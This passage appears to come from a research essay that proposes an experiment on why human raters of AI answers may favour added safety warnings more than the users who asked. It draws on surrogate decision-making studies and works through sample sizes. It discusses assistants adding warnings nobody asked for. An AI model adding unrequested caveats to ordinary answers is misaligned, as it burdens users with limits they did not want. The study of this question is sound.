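Even these percentages can flatter the surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, patients and surrogates agreed 96% of the time about a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of each group wanted the drug, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

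kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 0.18 is poor. The same problem would affect a study of caveats. If 80% of users prefer the short ibuprofen answer, a rater who always picks it will agree with 80% of them, even without knowing anything about them.

The stroke study also contains some evidence that surrogates' choices tend to differ from patients' in one direction, which matters more for the proposed explanation. When the choice was between the drug and a standard clinical trial, 21.5% of patients would have joined the trial, but only 13.5% of surrogates chose it for them.

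Knowing a patient personally may not help surrogates much in predicting what the patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) compared surrogates with a simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. A company might therefore learn more about which caveats users want by surveying a few thousand of them than by asking raters to imagine what each user wants.

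### Does it help to imagine being the user?

OpenAI told contractors to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive themselves. This instruction might remove any extra caution that comes from choosing for a stranger. A study of couples suggests the exact wording would matter.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness. Treatment would either restore the patient's health or leave them bedbound or unaware, and without it the patient would die. The chance of success varied from 90% to 10%. Participants said when they would accept the treatment for themselves and for their partner, and when they thought their partner would accept it.

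On average, participants would accept the treatment at a chance of success 6.7 percentage points lower when choosing for their partner than when choosing for themselves. Their predictions of what their partner would accept differed from their own choices by 1.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So they were more protective of their partner than of themselves, but didn't expect their partner to want that protection. Their choices for their partner still followed their predictions closely (correlation 0.86), as though they had started with their partner's wishes and then added some caution.

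If raters behave like this, asking them "Which answer would this person choose?" should remove most of the difference, while asking "Which answer is better for this person?" should not. But taking someone's perspective doesn't always have this effect. *Developmental changes and individual differences in risk and perspective taking in adolescence* (2008) reports that adolescents took fewer risks when they chose from the experimenter's perspective than when they chose for themselves. They may have thought, perhaps correctly, that the experimenter was more careful than they were.

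Surrogates don't always focus on predicting what the patient would choose, either. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when told to decide as the patient would. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than the patient's preferences. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own.

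Telling raters to imagine being the user would therefore probably reduce any self-other difference without making them good judges of what a particular user wants. They might mostly substitute their own tastes for the user's, which would be good enough for training an assistant if raters and users had similar tastes on average.

### An experiment with one added warning

Researchers could ask each participant to write down three questions they really want answered: one about health, one about money and one about an everyday matter such as cooking. They would then randomly assign half the participants to judge answers to their own questions. Each of the others would judge answers to the questions of one person in the first half. The two groups would contain similar people and judge answers to the same questions, so neither the people nor the questions could explain a difference in their judgments.

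Researchers can have people judge answers to their own questions. For the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 people held 1,833 conversations with AI assistants about recipes, gifts, travel and learning skills, and rated the replies. The researchers set the tasks but told people to follow their real needs and preferences.

For each question, an AI model would write a complete answer, and the researchers would make a second version by adding a sentence or two of warning. Participants would rate which version was better for the asker, from 1 (strongly prefer the plain answer) to 9 (strongly prefer the warning). Mayiwar used a similar scale for his main analysis because it is more sensitive than a simple choice. Strangers would also see a short note from the asker about relevant facts such as age and health. This would reduce, but not remove, the difference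 in what the two groups know.

In the control pairs, the added text would be as long as a warning but wouldn't warn of anything. It could be a list of brand names for ibuprofen. If a stranger likes the warning only because she minds the extra reading less than the man with the headache does, she should also be more tolerant of the brand names than he is.

Before participants choose, the researchers would tell half of each group that a reviewer will read one of their choices and their reasons for it, and may withhold a $5 bonus. The researchers wouldn't say what the reviewer prefers, but would ask participants afterwards what they had expected the reviewer to prefer.

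Participants would also complete a survey on several subjects a few days earlier. In it, they would estimate how many people in 1,000 might come to harm after reading various plain answers, and how likely they would be to come to harm themselves. This would measure the belief behind the third-person effect, that other people are more easily influenced than they are. Asking on the same day might make participants think about harm just before choosing.

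The table gives the predictions for three of the four groups, compared with people who judge answers to their own questions and expect no check. "More" means a stronger preference for the warning.

| Explanation | Own question, with a check | Stranger's question, no check | Stranger's question, with a check | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra caution for other people | Same | More | More | The harmless extra text gains nothing |
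| Fear of criticism | More, if they expect the reviewer to want warnings | Same | More, if they expect the reviewer to want warnings | People who expect the reviewer to dislike warnings choose fewer |
| Not feeling the burden of reading | Same | More | More | The harmless extra text gains as much as the warning |
| Belief that others are easily harmed | Same | More | More | There is no difference among people who think others are no more at risk than themselves |
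| Weaker fear of someone else's rare harm | Same | Less | Less | The drop is largest where askers are most afraid |
| No real preference about a stranger's question | Same | Closer to an even split | Closer to an even split | People often change their choice when they see the same pair again |
| Instructions, or different questions, in ordinary rating work | Same | Same | Same | A gap appears once the researchers add the instructions or change the mix of questions |

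A lack of preference could easily be mistaken for caution. If askers prefer the plain answer 60–40 and strangers split evenly, strangers will seem to favour warnings. But there may be other questions on which askers prefer the warning 60–40, and an even split on those would make strangers seem to dislike warnings. Cautious strangers should favour the warning more than askers do on both kinds of question.

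Comparing the three subjects would also help to separate the possible causes. If strangers follow social norms, they should favour warnings about health more than askers do, but perhaps not warnings about money or cooking. A similar difference on all three subjects would fit the broader complaint that assistants warn too much about everything.

The researchers could add a fifth group that sees a stranger's question and guesses which answer the asker preferred. If these people favour warnings less than those who choose what is better for the stranger, companies could reduce the caution by changing one line of the instructions.

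### How many people would it take?

For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

Here d is the true effect size. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For d = 0.30, which is about the average medical effect in the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues, each group needs about 175 people. For d = 0.10, each group needs about 1,570.

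Planning for an effect smaller than 0.30 would be safer. The estimate after correcting for possibly missing studies was 0.194, which requires about 420 people in each group. Detecting the average money effect of 0.036 would require about 12,000 in each group, so an ordinary experiment that found no difference on financial questions would be weak evidence that there is none. If raters simply chose between the two answers instead of using the nine-point scale, each group would need about 220 people rather than 175 to detect an increase from 50% to 63%.

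It takes more people to find out whether a check changes the difference between askers and strangers. This is an *interaction*, a difference between two differences:

(strangers − askers, with a check) − (strangers − askers, without one).

The result depends on four averages, each with its own random error and each based on only a quarter of the participants. If the difference is 0.30 with a check and zero without one, the experiment needs about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 altogether, four times as many as the simple comparison. If a check only doubles the difference, from 0.15 to 0.30, the experiment needs about 5,600 people.

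A sample of 1,400 would be a reasonable compromise. If the researchers combined the groups with and without a check, they would have 700 askers and 700 strangers, enough to detect a difference of 0.15 between them. They could still miss a difference of 0.10.

Collecting many ratings from each person doesn't solve this problem, because someone who likes one warning will probably like the next. If r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, then m ratings from that person are worth only

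m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

ratings from different people. The 115 people in the satisfaction dataset rated 8,060 replies, or about 70 each. If r were 0.2, those 8,060 ratings would be worth only about 540 ratings from different people. However many ratings a person gave, they could never be worth more than five.

Even so, extra ratings help, and strangers can supply them much more easily than askers can. A stranger could judge a dozen medical questions in an hour, but few people have a dozen of their own that they want answered that day.

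### Problems that would remain

The stranger in this experiment exists, but the choice doesn't affect him, so participants may treat him as hypothetical. The researchers could make the choice matter by sending him only the answer that the participant picked. That would make the task more like deciding for someone else but less like rating, since a rater's choice almost never reaches the person who asked. Both versions are worth trying, because if extra caution appeared only when the chosen answer reached the stranger, the effect would be real but would probably not explain what paid raters do.

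The researchers also couldn't ethically give anyone an unsafe answer. They would have to screen out questions where leaving out the warning could do serious harm, such as one from a man with heart failure who wants to take ibuprofen. Participants who realised this would have less reason to be cautious, so the experiment could underestimate how cautious raters are on riskier questions.

Losing a $5 bonus is a mild penalty compared with losing a job that pays $50 an hour, so accountability could still matter at work even if the check had no effect. A company could run a stronger test by telling a random half of its own raters that someone will review their choices. It would need the raters' consent and would have to avoid hinting at which answer it wanted.

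Finally, participants may guess what the researchers are looking for, since it is easy to notice that only one answer has a warning. The comparison should be harder to spot if each participant judges only their own questions or only a stranger's, and if the study also includes pairs that differ in tone or detail. But participants who notice the warnings may choose the answers that have them because that looks responsible, especially on a stranger's behalf. This would produce the gap that the proposed explanation predicts, so the researchers should ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether the gap remains among those who didn't guess.
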